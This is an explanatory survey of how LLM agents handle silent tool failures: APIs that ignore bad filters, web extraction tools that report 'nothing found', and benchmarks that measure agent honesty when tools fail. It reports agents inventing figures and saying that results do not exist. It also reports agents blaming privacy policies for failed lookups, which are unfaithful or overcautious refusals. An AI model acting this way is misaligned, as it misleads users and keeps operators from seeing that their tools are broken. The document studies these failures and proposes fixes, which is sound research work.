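| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service does not recognize the term "vice_president", so it returns no results. An agent could easily conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the range contains a hyphen, the service ignores the size filter, which is why the last two counts are identical. Li and colleagues consider this the more dangerous failure. An empty result may raise suspicion, but a list of 160,884 real people looks like a good answer, even though most work at companies of the wrong size.

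Their test for such failures compares three calls that differ in one parameter. Call A gives the parameter a valid value, call B gives it an altered value, and call C leaves it out. The signature of a call, sig, consists of the number of results and the identities of the first five. If the service does not reject B with an error, there are four possibilities:

- If sig(B) = sig(A), the service understood the altered value, and nothing is wrong.
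- If B returns nothing but A returns results, the failure is a silent empty.
- If sig(B) = sig(C), the service ignored the filter, which is a silent drop.
- Any other result is a silent coercion, meaning that the service read the value as something else.

In the example, "51-200" gives the same result as no size filter, so it is a silent drop. The test works only with a filter that normally changes the result. If A and C match, the filter may have made no difference to this query, or the service may always ignore it. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason, so they may have missed some silent drops.

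An agent's tool could run a similar comparison during normal use. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes one version, which changes a filter's value and checks that the result changes too. Exact checks of this general kind were possible for 61 of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs.

### Which errors the service reports

Li and colleagues conclude that whether a service reports a bad value depends on the form in which its developers publish the rules. An API's schema, its machine-readable description, can list a parameter's permitted values or set limits on them, so that a program can reject anything else. A program can't easily enforce a rule that appears only in a sentence for human readers.

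Of the 721,320 parameters examined in 2,501 public API descriptions, only 7.5% had a list of permitted values, and 15.2% had any rule that a program could check. Many of the others, such as a person's name, need no such rule, so a better measure of the problem is how often a rule appeared only in prose. This happened at least once in 40.1% of the descriptions. It was much rarer among individual parameters, of which 0.3% had a list of permitted values only in prose, 1.6% a format and 0.5% a numerical limit.

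A further test sent 219 altered values to live services from 27 vendors. The services interpreted 47 of them correctly. Of the other 172, 111 were covered by a schema rule that a program could check, and all of these produced an explicit error. The remaining 61 were covered only by a rule written in prose, and 44 of them failed silently.

Li and colleagues reached every vendor through Monid, a platform that gives access to many APIs and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's checker raised 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. The 111 out of 111 result therefore shows that a checker works when it has rules to check, but it does not show that the vendors would have reported the same errors to an agent that contacted them directly.

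The 44 silent failures come from the vendors, since those requests had passed Monid's check. However, the 61 cases often used several altered values of the same parameter, so they are not independent, and the rate for other services could be quite different.

All four authors disclose in the paper that they are affiliated with Monid, which sells access to APIs through a checking layer and so benefits from evidence that such layers are useful. The audit of public descriptions does not depend on Monid's platform, and the authors have released their data and the identifier of every call.

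The checker's error messages were also much better than the vendors', which contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". Each of the checker's messages named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, so an agent could correct the request.

### What agents did with the empty results

Li and colleagues next tested twelve models from eight families, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.6, on ordinary tasks such as finding engineers at US companies. One parameter, the person's department, accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. When the descriptions of two other parameters listed every permitted value, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

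Adding the permitted values to the schema reduced silent failures for the department parameter from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. But a permitted value is not always the right one. The list of departments that Li and colleagues recovered by trial and error has no term for engineers, so a model that must choose from it may return people from a related department.

To measure the effect on users, they ran the full agent loop, with up to four turns per question. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result that a wrong term had caused:

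- In 12% of these, the agent tried a different value. Li and colleagues count this as detecting the failure.
- In none of them did the agent recover the missing results.
- In 41%, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any reservation.
- In 12%, the agent invented a figure.

One agent answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another gave a figure of 5 to 7 million, which did not come from the tool.

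The 12% probably understates how often the agents suspected a problem. Most answers expressed some reservation, and one suggested that the department value might need to be different, but none of this counted as detection without a second attempt.

The second attempts failed because the agents tried synonyms. In a search for information security staff, they changed "information security" to "security", "cybersecurity" or "infosec", but the term the service accepted was "it". One agent looking for engineers removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records of people in all kinds of jobs. Removing a filter is a good way to test whether it caused the empty result, but only if the agent remembers that the new results come from a broader search.

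These figures describe a case that Li and colleagues chose for its difficulty. They repeated the experiment with two other vendors and found no silent empties in 355 calls. One service required language codes such as "en" and "fr", which the models used correctly without instructions. The other described the condition of a car as "used or new" but also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received ordinary used cars. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their three-call test cannot detect it because the request is valid and the filter works, so finding the mistake requires a comparison with the user's question.

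A tool with more parameters also gives a model more chances to make errors. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of the people-search service, two models filled in, on every call, a value they could not have known, while five others never did. The main experiments therefore showed the models only the three parameters they needed.

### Why simulated tools hide these failures

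Real services are slow and change often, so some benchmarks simulate them. StableToolBench, for example, uses stored responses and a simulator based on GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues object that a simulator bases its responses on the API's documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will ignore a badly formatted range. An agent can therefore score well on the simulation without ever facing a filter that the real service would ignore without reporting an error.

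Li and colleagues go a little too far when they say that simulated tools cannot return plausible results that violate the user's filter. MirrorAPI, a later simulator, learned from recorded requests and responses from more than 7,000 real endpoints, and it could in principle reproduce this failure if the recordings include it. Developers can also add the failure deliberately. AgentNoiseBench inserts five categories of fault into tool responses, but according to Li and colleagues none of them covers this failure.

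### Missing data in scientific tools

In an audit of real scientific tools, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) found related problems even when the agent's request was correct. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* covers 15 biological databases and similar resources in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific tools. A small program called a wrapper translates requests and responses between the agent and each database's API.

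An AI system compared the documentation of each resource, its API and its wrapper to find suspected gaps, and wrote questions to test them. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite answered the questions. Two authors then reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 of these to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20).

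In one case, the API of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty value for a model's organism, although the organism appeared elsewhere on the website. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies, a missing filter led the agent to include trials that did not fit the question. The API of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, limited the number of results, and the agent presented the partial list as complete. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally told the user about explicit errors, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete.

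The questions targeted gaps that the AI system already suspected, so the 91 out of 198 does not measure how often scientific tools fail. Singh and colleagues also define silent failure more broadly than Li and colleagues, including website features that the API does not offer, such as the pathway-mapping tools of KEGG, a database of genes and their functions. An agent that asks for such a feature may simply have fewer tools than a person using the website, without receiving a false report of success.

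## Why does an extraction tool report "no relevant information"?

An extraction tool reports "no relevant information" when it finds nothing useful in the text it examined. That text may have been the whole page, part of it or an error message, so the page may still contain the answer.

Some extraction tools remove menus and other clutter by fixed rules. Others give the page and the agent's goal to a second language model, the reader model, and return only what that model selects as relevant. Some tools do both in turn.

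### Removing clutter by rules

Rule-based extractors turn the page's source into a tree of nested elements, such as headings, paragraphs and menus, and then identify which elements hold the main content. Mozilla's Readability, for example, scores elements by text density, since articles have long paragraphs and menus have short links. Trafilatura, a popular extractor, applies hand-written patterns and falls back on a method like Readability's. Rule-based extractors return the main content as text and discard everything else. They don't take the agent's question as input, so they return the same text for every question.

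Such rules work best on articles. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 extractors on 2,008 pages of seven types. The main measure compares the extracted words with a reference text. Let P be the share of extracted words that belong to the main content, and R the share of the main content's words that the extractor kept. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows the results for four of the extractors on the 1,497 pages of the development set. Resiliparse is rule-based like Trafilatura. MinerU-HTML uses a small language model to label each element as content or clutter, also without being given the question. Foley's own rs-trafilatura identifies the type of page before applying rules.

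| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | MinerU-HTML | rs-trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.924 | 0.871 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Documentation | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.931 |
| Service | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.843 |
| Forum | 0.575 | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Product | 0.562 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.670 |
| Listing | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.704 |
| Product grid | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

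The low scores have specific causes. Some extractors treat anything labelled as a comment as clutter, which removes most of a forum thread. Details on product pages are often in a block of data that visitors don't see, and many extractors ignore it. On a listing page, an extractor may keep one item and drop the others. The museum's visitor page probably resembles a service page, whose content is spread over 5 to 15 separate sections.

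Foley also checked for short phrases that any correct extraction should contain. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of them, and the best extractor, rs-trafilatura, kept 75.6%. Foley had tuned rs-trafilatura on these pages, but it also scored higher than Trafilatura on 511 pages set aside for testing (0.903 against 0.841).

Extraction tools can be particularly weak on tables, which matters for prices and timetables. *PACE* (2026) reports that Trafilatura scored 0.000 on one set of financial tables, while the paper's own extractor scored 0.919. *AICC* (2025), which introduced MinerU-HTML, reports a smaller gap on pages with tables, with MinerU-HTML scoring 0.769 and Trafilatura 0.551. Developers tend to choose tests that suit their own tools. For example, *AICC* puts MinerU-HTML 18 points ahead of Trafilatura overall, while Foley found a lead of under 4 points, though with a somewhat different measure.

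Model training also provides indirect evidence that the choice of extractor affects how much usable table content survives. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) trained language models on text from web pages with tables, then asked them questions about tables. With these pages as half of the training mix, the model scored 12.4 when Resiliparse extracted the text and 3.4 when Trafilatura did.

### Reading the page with a second model

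A tool with a reader model takes an address and a goal, such as "find the adult ticket price". It downloads the page, converts it to text, shortens the text if necessary, and puts it in a prompt with the goal.

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this kind of tool. When the agent writes a search query, the system retrieves up to ten documents. The same model then runs separately as the reader, with the query, the agent's reasoning so far and the documents as input. It writes an analysis and then a short result, and only the result enters the agent's reasoning. If the documents contain nothing useful, the reader is instructed to write "No helpful information found."

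The reader step helped a little. With the model QwQ-32B-Preview, Search-o1 averaged about 44% correct across four sets of multi-step questions, compared with about 42% for a search agent without the reader. These scores don't measure how often the reader missed an answer. When a run ended without a final answer, Li, Dong and colleagues substituted the answer the model gave without searching, which could hide some of the reader's failures.

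Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's research agent described in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), has a page-visiting tool that downloads the page through an outside service and retries if the download fails. The tool keeps at most 95,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the page and prompts a reader model for evidence and a summary. If the reader returns almost nothing, the tool shortens the page and tries again, eventually using only the first 25,000 characters. It doesn't report any of these steps to the agent.

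If the download fails, the agent receives the message "The provided webpage content could not be accessed", followed by a statement that "no information is available". The tool sends the same message when the page loads normally but the reader's output is in the wrong format. The message appears under the same heading as a successful result, which introduces "the useful information" for the agent's goal.

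Claude Code's WebFetch tool has no fixed phrase for finding nothing. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent analysis, the tool converted the page to Markdown, cut it to 100 kilobytes and gave it to the small model Haiku 3.5 with a prompt for "a concise response based only on the content above". The model therefore generates its own wording when the page lacks the requested information, such as a price. In newer versions, according to Anthropic's current documentation, a built-in subagent (a helper agent with its own conversation) may call WebFetch and pass the answer to the main agent, which still doesn't receive the page itself.

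Tools without a reader model can more easily distinguish between types of failure. ToolUniverse's web page tool prints each page to a PDF and extracts the text from it. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.url_tool* has separate error messages for the two steps, "Failed to render webpage to PDF" and "No text could be extracted from rendered PDF." When a fetch fails, Anthropic's API tool returns the error code "url_not_accessible" in a response with HTTP status 200, so a program that checks only the status will miss the error.

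### Five causes of the same message

Suppose the agent asks for the museum's adult ticket price and the tool reports that it found no relevant information. There are at least five possible explanations:

- **The page lacks the answer.** The museum lists its opening hours but no prices. The report is correct.
- **The tool removed the answer.** The price was in a table that the rules discarded, or beyond the point where the tool cut off the text.
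- **The reader missed it.** The price was in the text, but the reader model overlooked it or left it out of its summary.
- **The goal was badly worded.** The agent asked for "ticket prices", and the page says "Entry is free for everyone." A literal-minded reader may report that the page contains no ticket prices.
- **The page never loaded.** The reader received a bot check or a shell and correctly found no price in it.

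In all but the first case, the museum's page may well contain the answer. The reader may still have worked correctly in several of these cases, because it can assess only the text it was given.

Anthropic's documentation calls WebFetch "lossy by design" and warns that if a result states that a page doesn't mention something, this "may only mean the prompt didn't ask about it." Users can open the details of a fetch to see Claude's question and the answer it received. Qianwen's *web scraping* documentation describes a similar record for developers, with the goal and output of each call to Alibaba's extraction tool. Such records can help a person trace a badly worded goal afterward, but the agent needs the information while it is still working on the question.

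The reader model can also fail. Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, an error message from an overloaded reader model could reach Claude as if it were the page's content. The tool now retries and, if that fails, returns an error.

A tool that combines the two kinds of extraction can lose information at either step. The page-visiting tool in *RE-TRAC* (2026), a study of research agents, runs Trafilatura first and then summarises the result for the agent's goal. If Trafilatura drops the museum's price table, even a perfect reader model cannot find the price.

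The output format can also make failures harder to see. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) prints the full instructions for its reader model, which must return a rationale, evidence and a summary. The format has no field for reporting that the text is an error page or stops mid-sentence. A reader model that receives a bot check has to report this in a field intended for something else, or leave it out.

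### How much text do tools cut off?

How much a length limit cuts depends on how long pages are. In Foley's collection, the main content had a median length of 9,669 characters for articles and 16,385 for documentation. The Model Context Protocol tool's default limit of 5,000 characters therefore covers about half of the median article and less than a third of the median documentation page. The longest text in the development set had just under 50,000 characters, so a limit of 100 kilobytes would rarely cut anything if the tool removed all clutter first.

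Most tools don't remove all the menu text. In one test of Anthropic's API tool, Claude estimated that menus took up roughly the first 60% to 65% of a short page's text, according to *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*. On a page with long menus, the content may begin close to the cut-off.

*Platform Comparisons*, from the same testing project, compared how six AI products handled long pages in 2026. The results differed widely:

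- For Anthropic's API tool, the tests give two estimates of the default limit, about 20,700 characters and about 100 kilobytes of rendered content. Claude blamed the missing text on scripts that had not run, when the actual cause was the length limit.
- In the programming tool Cursor, the amount ranged from 28 to more than 240 kilobytes, depending on which download method the system chose. The shortened text looked complete, and the agents didn't report that anything was missing.
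- GitHub Copilot's page tool returned excerpts ranked by relevance. It marked the gaps, but sometimes put the excerpts together in the wrong order.
- The tests found no fixed limit for Google's and OpenAI's tools.

The sixth product, Windsurf Cascade, divides the page into chunks instead of cutting it off at a fixed point. It gives the agent an index, and the agent requests the chunks it wants. Agents often read everything when there were fewer than about 14 chunks, but only scattered samples when there were more than 50. The index is supposed to summarise each chunk, but *Friction Note*, a report on the same tests, describes a run in which the summaries were empty. In another test, the agents had to find one section of a Wikipedia page that Cascade had divided into 92 chunks. An agent running on Minimax M2.5 read about five of them, which happened to include the right section. If it had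 missed that section, it could have reported that the section did not exist.

These tests used a few runs per product, and companies often change their limits, so the exact numbers may already be out of date. The more lasting problem is that an agent can work with part of a page without detecting that the rest is missing.

### How often does the reader miss the answer?

Direct measurements are scarce because most studies score only the agent's final answer. The nearest evidence comes from a search tool. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) used a language model to judge Wikipedia passages. The tool dropped every passage the model rejected and, if none remained, reported that it had found no reliable results.

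Chandradevan and colleagues count it as a false refusal when the tool reports finding nothing although the answer was available. When the agent was the small model Qwen3-8B, this happened at least once for 28.4% of the answerable questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and for 34.3% of those in HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions.

That probably overestimates how often a reader misses an answer. The answer was somewhere in the collection, but the agent's query may not have retrieved the right passage, in which case the judge correctly rejected what was retrieved. Accuracy fell by only about one point for Qwen3-8B on both sets of questions, but it fell from 54.0% to 45.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, where the tool refused at least once on 51.7% of the answerable questions.

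Summaries can lose details even when they are drawn from the right passage. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe building a research assistant that answers questions from a group's own scientific papers. During development, they found that summaries were dropping numbers needed to answer some questions. The assistant abstained because its own tool had removed the evidence, though the abstentions looked like appropriate caution.

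A larger reader model doesn't necessarily help. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) tested an agent that searches with both text and images. The agent averaged 67.9 with a separate 8-billion-parameter reader and 67.2 with a 30-billion-parameter one. It scored about two points higher when it was trained to summarise the pages itself, possibly because a model trained for the whole task learns which details it will need later.

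### A worked example

These invented numbers show how the causes combine. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 pages and 20% of them fail to load. The answer is on 60% of the pages that load and 60% of those that don't. When a page with the answer loads, the reader misses it 10% of the time. The reader never invents a finding, and the tool reports "nothing found" for every page that fails to load.

| | Page contains the answer | Page lacks the answer |
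|---|---|---|
| Did not load: "nothing found" | 120 | 80 |
| Loaded: "nothing found" | 48 | 320 |
| Loaded: answer found | 432 | 0 |

The tool reports "nothing found" for 120 + 80 + 48 + 320 = 568 pages, or 56.8% of the total. Of these, 168 contain the answer, so an agent that always took the message to mean that the page lacks the information would be wrong about 30% of the time.

In general, let f be the share of pages that fail to load, a the share that contain the answer, and m the reader's miss rate. Then

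P(nothing found) = f + (1 − f)(1 − a + am)

P(page has the answer, given nothing found) = a(f + (1 − f)m) / P(nothing found)

In this example, reporting failed pages separately would help more than improving the reader. Halving the reader's miss rate to 5% lowers the 30% only to about 26%, because most of the missed answers are on pages that never loaded. If the tool reported those 200 pages separately, "nothing found" would apply to 368 pages, of which 48, or 13%, contain the answer. The agent would also know that the 200 failed pages are worth retrying, since 60% of them contain the answer.

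Suppose truncation also removes the answer from a quarter of the loaded pages that contain it. The share of "nothing found" reports that involve a page containing the answer then rises from 30% to about 41%. Reporting failed loads separately would lower that share only to about 33%, so the tool would need to report truncation as well.

### What a useful message would contain

The tool's message should first state whether the page loaded, with its status code, final address and title. If the title is "Just a moment" instead of "Plan your visit", the agent has good reason to doubt the result. The page-summary tool in *Traverse* (2026), a study of long web searches, does part of this by returning a separate status for the program that reads the page. But it hides retries and any switch to a backup method, so the agent can't tell which method produced the summary.

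The message should also state which goal the reader was given and how much of the text it received. "No price found in the first 20,000 of 46,000 characters" gives the agent a reason to read on, while "no price found in the complete text" is much better evidence that the page doesn't have one.

Finally, the reader should describe what it did find. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses a model to summarise web pages before checking claims against them, and instructs it to "just generally summarize the web page content" if a page is irrelevant to the claims. In the museum example, the agent would get either a summary of the opening hours or a description of a bot check, and the difference would be obvious. Fischer and colleagues' tools instead label each result "resolved", "not_found" or "thin_evidence", which separates a missing answer from a weakly supported one. The tools also keep the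 document's full text available for another look.

For the museum, a good message might read: "The page, titled 'Plan your visit', loaded with status 200. A search of all 6,200 characters found no adult ticket price. The page gives opening hours and directions." If the site had returned a bot check, the message might read: "The site returned a bot check instead of the page, so it is unknown whether the page lists prices."

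## Do agents notice a failure that the tool does not report?

Agents notice some unreported failures, but far fewer than reported ones. In one 2026 experiment, the agent gave a dishonest answer after about a fifth of the failures that looked like success, and after none of those marked as errors. In another experiment that year, agents failed to flag about two fifths of the wrong values that looked normal.

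### How fetch tools mark a failure

The Model Context Protocol has two ways of reporting an error. According to *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, an ordinary failure such as an API that does not respond returns a tool result with the field "isError" set to true and an explanation in words. The standard advises programs to pass these results to the model so that it can correct its request. A broken request, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error, which the program may keep from the model. *Errors*, in the protocol's developer documentation, defines a protocol error as one "the model never sees".

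Errors about invalid parameters also come back as tool results, because the designers of the Model Context Protocol classed them as tool errors instead of protocol errors. The protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that a model can fix a badly formatted date only if it receives the error message.

With Anthropic's models, developers who run their own tools have to set the error field themselves. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is down, and the developer's code returns text containing "HTTP 500" with "is_error" set to true. Claude then tells the user that the service is unavailable. But the field is optional, so if the code catches the error and returns empty text without setting the field, Claude receives an empty result that looks like a success.

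Anthropic's web fetch tool has a general error code for pages it could not access. It also has specific codes for addresses the rules forbid, too many requests, files that are neither text nor PDF, running out of allowed fetches, and internal errors.

Google Cloud's *UrlContextResult* lists four outcomes for Gemini's fetch tool: success, error, paywall and unsafe content. Google returns the status of each address in metadata with the model's answer, where the developer's program can read it. *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Raw* describes tests in which requests completed normally while the metadata recorded a retrieval error. An application that shows users only the answer would hide that error.

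None of these lists has a value for a bot check, a shell or the wrong page, although Google's paywall status comes close. The Model Context Protocol also lets a developer declare what form a tool's results must take, so that a program can reject a result without, say, a price field. That works for databases. It does little for a general fetch tool, whose result is a piece of text, because a bot check is a piece of text too. (How the wording and position of an error message affect the agent's next step is a matter for the later section on retries.)

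The model may still notice missing content on its own. In one test in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a long tutorial page came back with only its title, a notice and an empty menu. Claude correctly reported that the code examples were missing because they needed scripts to load. But the test was about the fetched text itself, whereas a user who asks for a ticket price does not ask the agent to inspect the page.

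### A benchmark in which every tool fails

Sethi and colleagues tested what an agent does when it makes a correct call but receives nothing usable. Their benchmark has 1,024 items, eight for each combination of 16 fictional internal systems (such as banking, stock control, flights and medical results) and eight types of failure. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account.

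The model must call the tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two, and cannot call it after that. Every call returns the same useless payload, so the only correct response is to report the failure.

A second model, the judge, labelled each response an honest report, a hedged answer, an unfaithful refusal or a fabrication, as defined at the start. The main measure, the dishonest rate, is the share of trials that end in a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal.

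The main analysis uses 688 of the items. The other 336 ask for something outside the tool's description, so a reply such as "I can't look that up" may be true.

The table shows the dishonest rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, under two system prompts. The deployment prompt instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as an operator's prompt might. The neutral prompt omits that instruction. Each type of failure has 86 items.

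| What the tool returned | Reported status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| A garbled value such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
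| A server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All types | | 10.17% | 14.10% |

Under the deployment prompt, 18.8% of silent failures led to a dishonest answer, compared with none of the 172 signalled failures. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore depends on how many signalled failures the benchmark contains.

The model's performance also varied widely across the silent failures. It did worst when something else appeared where the value should have been, and better when the value was visibly missing. The 45.3% figure counts repeating a placeholder as fabrication, so "The balance is [REDACTED]" and "The balance is $4,182.30" score the same, and the published rates do not separate them. The second reply is much more harmful, because a customer who reads the first will realise that something went wrong.

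The empty, incomplete and cut-off responses are probably the closest matches for web pages, with rates between 3.5% and 14.0%. An old copy of a page resembles the outdated values, at 18.6%.

The model almost never expressed doubt about a value it passed on. The judge labeled only one of 5,111 responses "hedged", so the lack of a warning is not a sign that the value is sound.

### How much depends on the prompt

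A stricter instruction to rely on the tool produced a dishonest rate of 12.06%, slightly below that of the ordinary deployment prompt, so the rate does not rise steadily with stronger wording. Results vary widely between the 16 systems, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14.10% rate runs from about 8% to 21%.

On three other models, fabrication rose when Sethi and colleagues switched from the neutral prompt to the deployment prompt. It rose by 6.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a tool fails, an instruction to trust it encourages the model to treat whatever it returns as the answer, although the instruction seems sensible when the tool works because it discourages the model from answering from memory.

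Many developers get this part of the prompt from an agent framework, a software package that comes with a ready-made system prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for dealing with a failed tool. They then tested three of these prompts. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with the prompt from smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's, which has the strictest requirement to give a final answer.

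The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures are only roughly comparable with the 14.10%. They come from a simpler set-up, in which the model responded to a replayed tool call in a single turn, and they include the questions outside the tool's scope.

### Blaming a policy instead of the tool

Nearly all the dishonest answers in this benchmark were fabrications. Unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses to the 688 main items. They may be more common when the system prompt mentions privacy or security. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found this pattern in four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B).

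Singh wrote 30 routine office requests for 12 simulated tools, such as one that retrieves contracts. Each tool returned status 200 with an empty list, a null value, an unknown error code or a record containing only an identifier. Neither the tool descriptions nor the first system prompt mentioned privacy or permissions. Under that prompt, one of 396 valid responses (0.25%) was an unfaithful refusal. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted or confidential information, the number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%).

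In one case, the user asked for the termination clause of a contract and the tool returned nothing usable, but the agent replied that the clause was "not available due to privacy and data security concerns". Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, the rest involved contracts, user profiles or staff records, and none involved stock levels or account balances.

Such answers give the user a false reason, and the user may give up or look for someone with the right permissions. The operator sees what looks like a properly enforced policy, so they may not repair the broken tool.

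However, Singh never ran the safety-worded prompt with working tools, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the agent would have withheld a medical record even after receiving it. If it would have, its refusal was overcautious but not an invented excuse for a failed tool. The prompt did tell it not to share confidential information. Singh responds, correctly, that no policy declared these particular records restricted, but a model could reasonably guess that medical records are confidential. The increase is too large to put down to chance, but the agent's reasons for refusing are less clear.

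Refusals are also difficult to label. In the one case under the first prompt, the agent claimed that the task exceeded the limits of its functions. A judge needs to see the tool's description to decide whether that claim is false. Sethi and colleagues warn about this because their own judge mislabelled refusals. On questions outside a tool's scope, a human annotator rejected all ten of the "unfaithful refusal" labels in the sample.

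Singh also reports that 56.6% of responses under the first prompt were fabrications, far more than the 8.43% that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached under a similarly neutral prompt. Much of the gap probably comes from how Singh defines fabrication. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. But a working database also returns an empty list when it has no matching record, so the first reply is a natural way to interpret an empty list. These agents mostly seem to have mistaken a failed lookup for a missing record, rather than made up a profile. An agent makes the same mistake when it reports that a museum's page gives no price although the page never loaded.

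Singh proposes a simple program to find unfaithful refusals in a running system. It flags a response that contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized" when the payload was empty or malformed. Under the first prompt, it raised no false alarms but missed the only unfaithful refusal, because the agent had blamed its functions rather than a policy.

### Making the agent declare whether it got the data

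Sethi and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by making the agent state the outcome in a fixed form. They add a short instruction to the system prompt that requires the model to write one line before answering, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value for the question.

This reduced the dishonest rate under the deployment prompt from 14.10% to 0.87%, or six items out of 688. Ninety-two items improved and one got worse. Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the payload but did not give it a named way to fail, helped less:

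| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Instruction to verify, added | 6.54% |
| Instruction to verify, replacing the instruction to rely on the tool | 4.51% |
| Declared status, added | 0.87% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked permission to do anything other than answer. They had prompted it to give the tool's value, and the status line added an instruction for when there was no value.

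That is plausible, but the instruction also lists examples of unusable results: errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. These cover six of the eight failure types in the benchmark. Sethi and colleagues chose the instruction using half of the 16 systems and confirmed it on the other half, but both halves have the same types of failure. The list can't explain the whole improvement, since it doesn't mention outdated values. Those led to 16 dishonest answers before the change and at most six afterwards, because only six dishonest answers remained in total. It is still untested whether the instruction would help agents notice a bot check, or a homepage sent in place of a price list.

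It worked less completely with the frameworks' own prompts. The dishonest rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt. With CrewAI's prompt, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight systems held back for confirmation.

The software around the agent can also use the status line without interpreting the rest of the answer. When the model declared FAILED, more than 99.6% of its answers were honest reports. When it left the line out, between 45.8% and 49.1% were fabrications, so a missing line is also a warning sign. Some answers correctly declared FAILED but then invented a reason for the failure.

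These results all have several limits. The tools were stubs, small programs that always return the same prepared response, so the experiment does not measure how often real tools fail in these ways. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with the full set of prompts. The other three models received an instruction to verify, which reduced fabrication in all of them, but significantly in only two. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the main model and may be biased towards its style of answer. One person checked the judge on a sample of 30 responses and agreed with 94.4% of its labels on the questions within the tools' scope.

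The most important gap in the declared-status results is that every payload in the benchmark is unusable, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The results therefore do not show how often the instruction makes an agent reject good data, which matters a great deal if most fetches succeed.

### Wrong values that look right

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did include a comparison with tools that worked. It used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading service and a travel agency. The fault occurred once, partway through the task, and the tools then worked normally again.

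Three of the faults come with an error message: a timeout, a tool that is no longer available and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeds but the program alters the result. It may shift a number by 20% to 60%, drop an item from a list or replace a field. This change is harder to spot than "[REDACTED]" because the altered value has the right type and form.

The experiment tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result of each affected tool call as a problem, based on the call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The judging model was not told whether there had been a fault.

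| Result of the tool call | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 306 | 26.8% |
| Plausible but wrong | 374 | 58.8% |
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

The three kinds of explicit error produced almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

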